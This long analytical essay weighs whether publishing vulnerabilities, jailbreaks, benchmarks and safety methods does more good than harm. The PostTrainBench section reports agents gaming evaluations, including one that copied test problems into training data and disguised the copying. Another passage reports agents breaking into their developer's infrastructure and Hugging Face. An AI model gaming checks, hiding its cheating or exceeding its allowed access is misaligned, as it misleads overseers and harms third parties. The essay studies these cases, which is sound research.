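Four sources measure how quickly attackers exploit published flaws, but they do it differently. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, counts from the release of a patch to the first known attack. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant* and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* give its earlier figures, and Kutscher's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives the latest. The Zero Day Clock, a website, starts counting when a flaw appears in the public CVE catalogue. Resilient Cyber's *The Zero Day Clock Is Ticking* (2026) lists its results. The security company VulnCheck also uses the catalogue date, but its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026)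 and *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) report how many flaws attackers were already using by then. The security company Rapid7, whose figure Penligent describes, stops counting when the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists a flaw as exploited, which may be some time after the first attack.

| Source of data | Counted from | Counted to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch | First known attack | Mean of 63 days (2018–19), 32 (2021–22), 5 (2023), −1 (2024), −7 (2025, estimated) |
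| Zero Day Clock | CVE entry | First confirmed attack or first exploit, depending on the page | Median of 771 days (2018), 84 (2021), 6 (2023), 4 hours (2024) |
| VulnCheck | CVE entry | First evidence of attack | Attacked by the day of entry: 23.6% (2024), 29.0% (2025), 23.4% (first half of 2026) |
| Rapid7 | CVE entry | Listing by CISA | Median fell from 8.5 days to 5 during 2025 |

A negative number means that the average attack came before the patch. The Google Threat Intelligence Group calls a flaw a zero-day if attackers use it before a patch is publicly available, and an n-day if they first use it afterward. Mandiant's average includes both, so it can fall even if nobody attacks any faster. For example, if attackers used every zero-day 20 days before its patch and every n-day 30 days after, the average would be 0 when 60% of the flaws were zero-days and −5 when 70% were. The real share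 of zero-days rose by about that much, from roughly 60% in earlier years to 70% in 2023, according to TechRadar's *Attackers are getting worryingly good at exploiting zero-days, Google Mandiant says*.

A zero-day is usually weak evidence about the effects of publication, since an attacker who exploits a flaw before it is published didn't learn of it that way. Dirty Frag is an exception, because its details came out before any patch. N-days are more useful here. StackHawk (2026) quotes Google's finding that attackers exploited 12% of them within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. If the median organisation takes 20 days to install a patch, attackers first exploited between 29% and 56% of these flaws while at least half of organisations were still exposed. Those percentages match 5, 12 and 23 of the 41 n-days that Mandiant studied from 2023, so they probably come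 from that small and fairly old sample.

The Zero Day Clock shows the steepest fall, but its figures are the least reliable. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, points out that one page of the site ends the count at a confirmed attack, while another ends it when an exploit becomes available. Hardly anyone kept systematic records of attacks in 2018, so an attack from that year may have entered the data only when someone logged it years later, which would make the early delays look too long. For 2024 the Clock counts 320 zero-days, while the database Jericho works on has 89. That database competes with the Clock's sources, but his other two objections don't depend on its numbers.

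A flaw's CVE date may differ from the day it became public. Marimo's flaw had no CVE number when the attack began, although a full advisory had been public for almost ten hours. Measuring from the CVE date would therefore record the attack as happening before publication.

Recent years have the opposite problem from 2018. If attackers first use a 2026 flaw in 2029, nobody can count it yet. Missing these late attacks can make the average time from disclosure to first attack negative, although StackHawk says it can only pull the average towards zero. Suppose attackers use two flaws five days before disclosure and a third two years after. The average is −5 days until the third attack happens, and then rises to 240.

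Sysdig's two reports cite the Zero Day Clock as evidence of a wider trend. The Clock's creator, Sergej Epp, works at Sysdig, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes and quantifies the effects of AI* (2026), so the cases in the reports and the trend don't come from independent sources.

### Weaknesses that nobody attacks

Attackers never use most flaws, and all of these averages leave those flaws out. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counts 495 flaws with first evidence of attack in the first half of 2026, or roughly one for every 70 new CVE entries. The ratio a year earlier was about one in 53. The average delay among attacked flaws can therefore be short even if a typical publication carries little risk. Counts of attacked flaws also differ by source. For the same six months, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* found 239 and CISA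 listed 82.

VulnCheck's breakdown by delay is the best recent evidence on whether defenders have time to act. The grouping and percentages here are simple arithmetic on its counts.

| First known attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By the day of the CVE entry | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days later | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| More than 31 days later | 548 (62%) | 304 (61%) |

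An organisation that installed the patch within a month would have done so before the first known attack in about three cases out of five, provided a patch was available when the entry appeared. That is much better than the Marimo and Langflow cases suggest.

The middle row, which covers attacks soon after publication, is less reassuring. Published details are most likely to have helped in these attacks, and attackers used almost as many such flaws in six months of 2026 as in all of 2025. VulnCheck nevertheless describes early attacks as steady, with about 200 flaws attacked within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025, apparently over the same months. Both can be true if the total stayed the same but more of the attacks came after publication. Attackers may be relying more on published details, or makers may be publishing sooner, so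 that attacks which used to come before the CVE entry now come after it. VulnCheck also warns that evidence of attacks often surfaces late, so the 2026 figures will change.

### Whether AI made attacks faster

Mandiant's average had already halved, from 63 days to 32, by 2021–22, before AI agents could write working attacks, so they can't explain that part of the fall. Better detection may explain some of the later change. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* suggests it as one possible reason for the rise in zero-days in 2023. The same article reports that Mandiant found no consistent relationship between when an exploit was published and when attackers began using it, which is evidence against the idea that public code determined how quickly attacks began.

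Investigators who studied attacks in 2025 also think AI played only a small part in them. Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, writes that attackers use AI to speed up parts of their work, but that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. Most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures.

The evidence for 2026 is mixed. Sysdig says the speed of the Marimo attack "implies" that attackers are using AI to read advisories and build exploits. But its record of the session shows a short test script followed by commands, including a probable typing error, that Sysdig concludes looked manually typed. Either AI or a competent person could have written the script, since the flaw needed almost no work to exploit. The Langflow report doesn't attribute the attacks to AI. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered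 threats and our latest defenses* describes the first attacker the company has seen with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI. Google discovered the exploit before the attacker could use it widely, and thinks this may have prevented a large attack.

VulnCheck also looked at 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI tools. Attackers had used only 14 of them, or 1.3%. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, VulnCheck researcher Garrity takes this as a sign that AI is, for now, more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. The figure is weak evidence for that because it covers only reported flaws, and a criminal who finds one with AI won't report it.

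The experiments with agents show that AI can turn descriptions of weaknesses into attacks quickly and cheaply, but the field data don't show that attackers have used this ability often enough to change the averages. Good data on 2026 will take another year or two to accumulate because many of the attacks haven't happened yet.

### Shorter or longer delays

Anand wants software makers to treat every critical report as an emergency, researchers to push for shorter deadlines, and administrators to install patches immediately instead of waiting for a monthly maintenance day. Schneier quoted an open-source maintainer whose agents had found a flaw from little more than a rumour. In September 2026 that maintainer concluded that open-source projects will need to change how they handle security fixes. Willison likewise argued that embargoes in their current form don't fit how quickly flaws are now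 found.

The usual argument for publishing a flaw sooner is that other people will find it anyway. Rediscovery makes secrecy less protective than it used to be, and can reduce the benefit of waiting to almost nothing. But waiting does harm only if earlier publication would have let somebody do something useful, such as finish the patch sooner or switch off the affected program.

Arora and colleagues' estimate from the early 2000s, that instant disclosure brought patches almost 29 days sooner, gives a rough idea of the first benefit. Suppose a maker would take 60 days to patch a secret flaw but 31 days to patch a public one. Suppose also that attackers strike as soon as they know about the flaw, and that they have a fixed chance of finding it each day it stays secret. The 60 days and the daily chances are invented. The table shows the expected number of days when attackers know about the flaw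 and no patch exists.

| Daily chance that an attacker finds the flaw | Kept secret until the patch | Published at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 days | 31 days |
| 20% | 56 days | 31 days |

Keeping a flaw secret is better as long as the daily chance of someone else finding it is below about 2.7%. Anand's eleven reports in six weeks suggest that the chance is well above that for some easy flaws, but it may be far below that for a flaw that only a handful of experts could find. Any single deadline for all flaws is therefore hard to defend.

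The 29-day figure may also be out of date. When the average attack came two months after the patch, a patch that arrived a month sooner could protect many users. If attackers now act within a day of publication, a maker that needs a month to write the patch leaves everyone exposed for that month, even if publication made it hurry. Schneier's explanation of why head starts work also suggests that makers may respond to a private deadline almost as quickly as to publication. If so, a short private deadline would produce patches almost as fast without alerting attackers.

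Dirty Frag is the best argument for longer delays, or at least for waiting until a patch exists. Once the details were public, Linux users could do little except switch off the affected parts of the system. A short fixed deadline would leave users in the same position whenever a flaw was hard to fix. Zendel and colleagues allowed for this by giving AI companies extra time when a fix was under way.

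Tony Camp of Manifest, a software-security company, would keep the advisories as detailed as they are and speed up the response to them. In *Manufacturing Business Technology*, he argues that organisations lose most of their time finding out whether they run the affected program, and that an up-to-date inventory of software components would let them check in minutes. The Marimo case fits his argument, since few security teams would have known whether one of their data scientists had installed it. But Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports a significant rise over the previous year in the number of flaws that organisations must patch because attackers are using them.

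### Hosted and open-weight models

Hosting a model nearly eliminates the 20-day delay before organisations install a patch, because customers use the model on the company's own computers. Once the company updates it, every customer has the repair. If a company can repair a jailbreak in a few days, researchers can publish after a short embargo with little added misuse.

Repairing the weakness is the hard part. A company might quickly add a filter for a particular attack, but changing how the model responds requires more training, then testing to check that it hasn't started refusing harmless requests. Updating a hosted model can also disrupt customers whose products depend on its behaviour, which gives the company a reason to leave old versions unchanged.

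There seems to be no public record of how long developers take to fix published jailbreaks, so the evidence is indirect. The jailbreaks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt still usually worked on GPT-4o, a model targeted in many of the original papers. OpenAI had evidently not blocked most of those attacks in the version they tested, though it may have blocked some elsewhere, such as through filters in its consumer products. Success rates were much lower on newer models, which suggests that fixes tend to come with the next model rather than as updates to the old one. If so, fixes take months at best, and some attacks still work on the next model.

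Someone could measure this delay by running the same published attacks, with the same harmful requests, on each hosted model every week and recording how long after publication each attack stops working. The results would be more useful for setting embargoes than any figure borrowed from software.

The maker of an open-weight model can release a safer version, but it can't make anyone switch. An organisation running an old copy of Langflow has a good reason to update, because the old copy puts its own passwords at risk. But someone who uses an old open-weight model to write fraudulent messages is putting other people at risk, and prefers the version with the weakness. Even if the maker released a complete fix the day after the weakness was published, that person could keep using the old copy indefinitely.

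Some flaws in open-weight models resemble ordinary software flaws. If a hospital runs such a model as an assistant and a hostile document makes it leak patient records, the hospital is a victim. It therefore has a strong reason to install a better version, and an embargo gives the maker time to produce one. When a flaw helps people misuse their own copy, an embargo cannot lead to a repair. It is useful only if other organisations use the time to prepare, such as a bank that improves its fraud checks or a platform that learns to recognise the model's output. The researcher would have to notify those organisations as well as the maker, and ninety days may be far too short for them, or needlessly long if nobody is preparing.

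## Whether evaluations and benchmarks speed up capabilities

A benchmark gives attackers little help unless its questions are themselves dangerous. The main worry about publishing one is K, the harm from faster capabilities, which it could cause in several ways. Rising scores can persuade investors to put more money into AI. Developers can use the benchmark as a target or turn its tasks into training material. If a task is scored automatically, the score can also serve as the objective that an automated research loop needs.

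### Christiano's case for sharing

*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, argues that teams testing what AI agents can do on their own should publish their tasks, their results and descriptions of what the agents did well and badly. It also supports publishing small improvements in agent design where these are hard to separate from the results. Christiano was arguing against some people worried about an AI takeover, who thought that measuring what models could do might itself be harmful. He wrote the piece at the request of ARC Evals, a testing team he had helped to start, which is now the independent nonprofit METR.

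His main reason was that people make worse decisions when they underestimate AI. A developer may take too few precautions, or wrongly assume that a model can't tell a test from the real world. Governments also respond largely to what AI systems can do. He thought a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

He accepted that publication could speed up progress, either by attracting investment or by helping researchers see what to work on. But he expected the effect to be small. The people pushing hardest for progress already know the models well, so published results mostly inform outsiders. Those same people are short of chips and trained researchers, and extra enthusiasm can't quickly supply either. Different people also tend to discover the same useful ideas independently. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several had discovered the benefit of having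 it write out its reasoning.

Christiano offered a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing are 5 to 10 times the harms of acceleration. In the earlier sum, D would then be 5 to 10 times K. If M is zero, the total is between 4K and 9K, and publication would still do more good than harm even if he had overestimated the ratio several times over. But the guess isn't based on data and mostly reflects how confident he was.

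### Half a day back

Christiano was optimistic about the downsides partly because he expected faster progress now to mean slower progress later. If few people are working on agents, many easy improvements remain, and investors will fund them quickly once agents look profitable. Making some of those improvements today leaves fewer for later. He guessed that improving agents enough to speed up AI by one day now would slow it down by half a day later. He also guessed that a later day is worth about twice as much as a day now, because researchers will have more relevant systems to study and will be working harder on the risks.

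Let *r* be the share of a day that comes back, and *v* the value of a later day compared with a day now. The net value of a one-day speed-up is

$$rv - 1$$

With his guesses, the total is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the speed-up does neither good nor harm. He was sympathetic to values of *r* from 0 to 0.9, which give totals from −1 to +0.8. He also thought a later day might often be worth much more than two, so the last column of the table uses four, an invented figure.

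| Share of the day returned | Total if a later day is worth 2 | Total if a later day is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

The calculation is very sensitive to *r*, which nobody has measured. Christiano noted that it could be negative. Speeding up every kind of AI progress by a day brings powerful AI exactly one day closer, so the average *r* across all kinds must be zero. If *r* is positive in neglected areas, it must be negative in areas that already have plenty of money.

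### His premises since 2023

Christiano said his argument would apply if companies were spending billions on larger models and only millions on agents. Agents are no longer neglected. Two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia wrote in January 2026 that agents' performance on long tasks was the "one exponential curve to bet on", and researchers at ByteDance and Alibaba now help build agents that train other models. Neither fact measures spending, but both suggest that *r* is well below the half he guessed. If a later day is still worth two earlier ones, any *r* below a half makes the speed-up harmful. He did expect investment in agents to rise quickly, so his reasoning may have been sound in 2023 but no longer apply.

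He also thought agents might become as useful as people before "any serious form of reward hacking", which means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. He reasoned that agents built from language models choose steps a person would approve of and don't need a measurable goal. Developers have since trained agents heavily on tasks a program can score.

That forecast has failed. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to train small language models and told them not to use the test questions for training. Another AI model checked the agents' work and flagged 23 cases of contamination by five agents. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and also the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. In one case it copied test problems into its training data and added a suffix to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. Claude's overall score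 was less than half that of the small models' official versions, so the cheating came well before agents could match human teams at this job.

In *Import AI 468*, Clark describes a more serious case from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own infrastructure and then into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Clark had no inside knowledge, but he thought the agents did whatever helped them complete their tasks and never set out to betray anyone.

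These cases weaken Christiano's claim that agents are an unusually safe way to build powerful AI, which was one reason he didn't mind speeding up their development. His claim that people need to know what agents can do is unaffected. Outsiders know how often Opus 4.6 cheated because Rank and colleagues published their audit.

### METR's graph and Moore's law

METR's best-known result, published in March 2025, is a graph of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR reported that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months.

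In 2026, a researcher who had written one of METR's tasks argued that publishing METR's graph probably makes AI more dangerous. The argument rests on a comparison with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Carver Mead, who coined the name, said in 1992 that the law was about human activity and what people feel allowed to believe. Gordon Moore, who co-founded a chip company, said in 2000 that it had become a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy. Chip makers believed that anyone slower than the curve would fall behind, so they all invested enough to keep up. The researcher thinks METR's graph now has the same effect on AI companies, even if none of them trains its models on METR's tasks.

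The main example is Sequoia, whose partners used METR's doubling rate to predict that agents would do a year of expert work by 2034. An article in *The Atlantic* also used the graph as evidence against an AI bubble. But these citations don't show that the graph led anyone to invest more. A fund that has already decided to back agents will look for a chart that supports its decision, and it can also see how fast AI companies' sales are growing. The researcher expects an effect because venture capitalists tend to follow one another. That is plausible, but it is inferred from a few prominent articles, which the researcher admits aren't a comprehensive selection.

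Christiano and his critic disagree about who learns from published measurements. Christiano thought they mostly informed people outside the field, and counted this in their favour. His critic thinks the public already has a fair idea of what AI can do from using it, so the graph is now most useful to AI companies, their suppliers and investors. Investors are a problem for Christiano's argument because they are outsiders too, and they may learn as much from the graph as a government does, then fund faster progress. The critic concedes that governments do use the graph. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, has cited it in calling for stronger safeguards.

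One commenter replied that the graph came out after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the earlier models on it, so it can't have influenced them. That is correct, and it means the original trend wasn't a self-fulfilling prophecy, but the graph could still have influenced later models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, much shorter than seven months, but that period began more than a year before the graph appeared, so the faster pace can't show whether the graph had an effect.

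The same commenter argued that capabilities depend on computing power, data and discoveries, which makes the trend more like a law of physics than like Moore's law. This reply is weaker, because people's beliefs certainly affect how much companies spend on computing, even if they may not affect how much capability a given amount of computing produces. Moore made the same point about chips.

METR says its purpose is to assess catastrophic risks and help people make good decisions about AI development. When it described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, it left out the transcripts and the details of its agents, and Christiano wanted it to become considerably more open. The critic accepts measurement in general and praises METR's tests of how well people can monitor a model. To do better on those tests, a developer has to make its model easier to oversee, whereas lengthening a model's time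 horizon requires making it more capable.

### Safety tests that track capability

A safety benchmark can encourage capabilities work if more capable models automatically score higher on it, because developers can then raise their scores just by building more capable models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how common such benchmarks are.

The researchers started with the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted combination of those scores that varied most between models. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, where a higher score always means a safer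 model, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
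| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the top four safety benchmarks tracked capability at least as closely as the capability benchmarks tracked each other. On the last two safety benchmarks, more capable models tended to behave worse.

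These correlations compare different models, so they don't show that raising a safety score makes a particular model more capable. A developer could teach a model to avoid the misconceptions in TruthfulQA without improving anything else. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may differ for models trained with newer methods.

A benchmark that correlates very highly with capability can still add little to K or D when it is published. Developers already have dozens of capability tests to aim at, and one more that ranks models in nearly the same order gives them little new to work towards. Ren and colleagues worried more that companies would present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. They recommended that anyone who creates a safety benchmark should report its correlation with capability.

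Benchmarks whose scores have a low or negative correlation with general capabilities look like the best ones to publish, provided they measure something real. Larger models won't automatically score better on them, so a developer that wants a better score has to work on the behaviour itself. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which benchmarks would have low correlations, and warned that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

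GPQA's creators wanted questions difficult enough for experiments in which people supervise models that know more than they do. GPQA has since become a standard test of capability, and it is one of the seven benchmarks that agents train models to do well on in *PostTrainBench*.

### A score for agents to improve

Rank and colleagues tested whether agents could do post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers turn a text predictor into a useful assistant. They gave each agent a small base model, a benchmark, internet access, one high-end graphics processor, ten hours, and a script that the agent could run at any time to score its model. The agent had to find its own data and write its own training code.

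In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 started with a model that solved none of the 20 programming problems it was given. The first round of training timed out after almost six hours. The agent cut the training data by about 90% and tried again, and the model scored 28.7%. With 48 minutes left, the agent trained once more and raised the score to 37.3%. The run cost $4.62 in model fees, plus up to $30 for the graphics processor. The agent used the score to decide which version to keep, so no person had to check the results during the run.

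Scores have risen quickly since the benchmark came out in March 2026. The abstract of the conference version of *PostTrainBench* already reported a higher best score, 27.9%. *TrainExplorer* (2026) and Clark report the later results in this table.

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base models before training | 7.5% |
| Base models shown a few worked examples | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 23.2% |
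| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% |
| *TrainExplorer*, using GLM-5.2 | 39.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41.8% |
| Locus, using Claude Opus 5 | 44.7% |
| Official versions of the same models | 51.1% |

The first part of this increase was easy because base models often know the answer but give it in the wrong format. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% mostly by fixing the format. The comparison with the official versions also favors the agents, because an agent trains each model for a single benchmark, while the official model has to do well on many kinds of tasks. The benchmark's creators tightened the rules against cheating in July, so earlier and later scores aren't perfectly comparable.

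The more recent gains are harder to dismiss. The start-up Intology says the benchmark's creators verified the result of its research agent, Locus. Claude Opus 5 scores 34.1% without Locus. On Intology's own version of the test, with more than 4,000 hours of processor time, Locus scored 51.6% and beat the official release of the small model it was improving. Clark expects an agent to beat the official versions on the standard test before the end of 2026.

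*PostTrainBench* is also the clearest example of a benchmark that gave developers a target. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists five earlier systems that improved performance on it. *TrainExplorer*, Locus and the paper's own system bring the total to eight in the benchmark's first year. OpenAI put a shorter version of the test in the safety report for GPT-5.6. Some of these teams would surely have worked on automated training anyway, but the shared benchmark saved them from writing their own tests and let each team see which of the others' methods were worth copying.

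Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their findings could help people build more capable systems as well as safer ones. They defend transparent benchmarking as a way to inform discussion about where AI development is heading. Christiano's case is similar, but he considered only people who read the results and then invest more or do better research, not an agent that uses the test itself.

Rank and colleagues didn't run the agents without the scoring script, so how much the score helped them is uncertain. The best available comparison comes from Gao and colleagues, who trained a model on records of other agents at work. The model reached 53.3 out of 100 on the shorter test when they kept only sessions that had raised the task's score and avoided common mistakes, and 30.7 when they filtered only for mistakes. The two versions learned from different sets of sessions, and the test had only twelve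 tasks, but the difference is large. A score appears to help developers choose what an agent should learn, as well as helping the agent during a run.

Papers can help the loop too. *TrainExplorer* gives its agents a library of more than 300 papers on training data and methods, and a planning step that picks promising ideas from it. On one small model, the system scored 37.8% with this step and 32.5% without it. The step also makes the agents consider several strategies before they start, which could have helped by itself, so the papers may account for only part of the gain.

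A safety score can drive a loop in the same way. The Anthropic agents that found better ways to correct deception had such a score to improve. If a published benchmark measures something like sycophancy, which gets worse as models become more capable, the loop it makes possible adds mostly to D.

### Benchmarks turned into exercises

The crudest way to train on a benchmark is to copy its questions. In *PostTrainBench*, an agent running MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times so that the model would memorise them. Memorising the questions raises the score without making the model better at science, so it adds almost nothing to K.

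Gao and colleagues used benchmarks in a way that does teach a skill. Their software collected three years of papers from seven leading AI conferences, along with tests from Inspect, an open evaluation platform that the UK's AI Security Institute created. Agents looked for papers with usable data, rebuilt the scoring and turned each test into an exercise in which an agent has to train a small model to do better on the test. This produced 547 candidates, of which 281 passed all the checks. Of those, 41 (about 15%) are safety tests.

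Frontier models then attempted the exercises, and the team trained two open-weight models on 324 of the best sessions. The larger model's score on *PostTrainBench* rose from 13.1% to 30.0%. GPT-5.5 scored 27.8% under the same conditions.

This is direct evidence that published benchmarks can be used to teach a model to do AI research. It is much weaker evidence about safety benchmarks in particular, because the team didn't try leaving out the 41 safety exercises. If every exercise had contributed equally, the safety exercises would account for about 2.5 of the 16.9 points gained, and other published tests could probably have replaced them. Some of the improvement must also have come from the stronger models whose work the smaller ones were copying.

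The checks also favoured safety tests that track capability, because Gao and colleagues kept an exercise only if the scores of a small base model and the much stronger GPT-5-mini differed by at least ten points. The safety tests most likely to end up as training exercises are therefore also the ones that add least to D.

Published transcripts also saved later agents part of the search for good training data. *PostTrainBench* put records of its agents' runs on its website, and Gao and colleagues went through them to see which datasets the agents had used. They then downloaded those datasets in advance for the agents in their own tests.

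### What a fast-rising score can show

A rapid rise in scores on a new benchmark doesn't by itself show that publishing it sped up progress, because scores would rise anyway as models improved in general. On *PostTrainBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9%, Opus 4.5 17.1% and Opus 4.6 23.2%. Publishing the benchmark can't have caused those gains, because the paper that introduced it already contained all three scores, and Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 months earlier.

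Steady progress can also look sudden because of how scores work. Suppose that a model's chance of answering a typical question is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a}}$$

where *a* is the model's ability minus the difficulty of the question. If *a* rises by one unit every three months, from −3 to 3, the score goes from 5% to 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. Ability improves at the same rate throughout, but the score rises by 7 points in the first three months and 23 points in the third. Researchers also tend to write benchmarks that current models fail and the next ones might pass, so many are published just before the steep part.

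A better test would be to write a large set of questions and publish a random half. Suppose that two years later the average score has risen from 20% to 80% on the public half and from 20% to 70% on the private half. The extra ten points are what developers gained from having those particular questions, through memorisation or practice. The test would not explain the fifty-point gain common to both halves. Publishing half of the questions could have contributed to that gain by drawing more money and researchers to the whole subject.

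## Whether safety methods also improve capabilities

A method for making models behave better can speed up capabilities more directly than a benchmark, because a company can build it into a product. Two cases are documented well enough to examine. One is a training method that helped turn language models into chatbots. The other is a discovery about how models work internally that helped engineers design a new kind of model.

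### Human feedback and the chatbot boom

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. It has three steps.

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and people choose the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a score.
3. The language model writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

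If the reward model gives two answers the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers A is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

so an answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. The reward model replaces people in the last step, which lets a limited number of human choices guide a lot of training.

Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as alignment research, and defended that decision in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Most machine-learning researchers he had talked to before 2017 thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took no interest in what would go wrong if it worked. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people would study its deeper problems, such as models learning to mislead their human judges. More ambitious proposals, including one in which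 AI systems debate each other, use the same components.

He thought RLHF had done little to speed up AI, because companies could get nearly the same result by training a model to imitate good answers, and would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. In a footnote added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years, and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

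Christiano's main critic was Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. Habryka argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the much less popular GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He compared its effect to $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano first called this unreasonable, but found it plausible once Habryka explained that he meant $10 billion out of a worldwide total of $200–500 billion, an increase of 2–5%. By the end of the exchange, they disagreed mainly about what would have happened without RLHF.

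| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Why ChatGPT succeeded | It was easy to use, and the public hadn't noticed how good models had become | RLHF accounts for at least half of its impact |
| What companies would have done without RLHF | Trained on good conversations, with a very similar effect | Struggled to make a chatbot reliable enough to sell |
| How much sooner powerful AI arrives because of ChatGPT's release | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

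The last row covers the release of ChatGPT, not the invention of RLHF. If RLHF accounts for half of ChatGPT's impact, Habryka's figure for RLHF is 4–8 weeks, and Christiano's would be well below his own 1–4 weeks.

The closest thing to a test of whether a safety method improves capabilities is a comparison of two OpenAI models from 2022. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate outputs that reviewers had rated highly, and trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paul Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested text-davinci-003 was a real but modest improvement. However, the two models may have been trained on different text, and training for both used human ratings, so the comparison shows at most what reinforcement learning added.

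Habryka's best evidence was Sydney, the Bing chatbot that Microsoft released in early 2023 and that became known for aggressive replies. He believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and that the result was too unreliable to sell. But his account of the training relied on an outsider's guess. Another commenter noted that Sydney often repeated itself, which older models trained without RLHF did not do, so Microsoft may have just trained it badly. Habryka agreed this was plausible. One commenter suggested that RLHF might improve typical answers only slightly but do a lot to prevent terrible ones, which would explain both pieces of evidence.

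OpenAI employed the people who developed RLHF, so it could have built ChatGPT even if they had never published a paper on the method. Habryka himself said that the only other capabilities laboratory to set up RLHF before ChatGPT was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. If so, the published papers had little effect on competitors for about five years. They probably helped more after ChatGPT, when other companies wanted to copy it quickly, but neither man estimated that effect.

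If someone else would soon have invented RLHF, its invention also deserves less credit for improving safety. Another critic made this point, and Christiano replied that doing something sooner still matters. But he conceded that most of the follow-up research he had hoped for didn't work on the models of the time. He had misjudged how large the models needed to be by a factor of about 100, so he could have worked on something else and waited for other people to develop RLHF. In the earlier sum, his optimism about K is easier to defend than his original estimate of D.

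### Induction heads and the H3 model

Interpretability research tries to work out how a model produces its answers. One of its best-known discoveries is the induction head, a part of a language model that looks for an earlier appearance of the current word and copies what came next. If "Marie Curie" appears in a text and "Marie" appears again later, the induction head makes "Curie" more likely to follow. Anthropic researchers argued that this kind of copying explains most of a model's ability to pick up patterns from the text it is given.

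*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used that finding to improve state-space models, an alternative to the transformer, which is the standard design for language models. A transformer compares every token with every earlier one, a process called attention, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. A state-space model reads the text once and keeps a running summary, so the computation grows almost in proportion to the length. At the time, state-space models were clearly worse than transformers at language.

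To find out why, the team trained small models on two artificial tasks. In the induction-head task, a model must recall which token followed a special marker. In associative recall, it must remember several pairs of items and, given one item, produce its partner.

| Two-layer model | Induction-head score | Associative-recall score |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D, an older state-space model | 35.6 | 86.0 |
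| Gated State Spaces, another | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3, the team's design | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older models could not remember what follows a particular event or compare tokens in different places. They built H3 to do both. One part of H3 holds the last few tokens, and another can hold information for the whole text. H3 multiplies signals together to check for a match. It can store a value when the right key appears and output that value when the key appears again.

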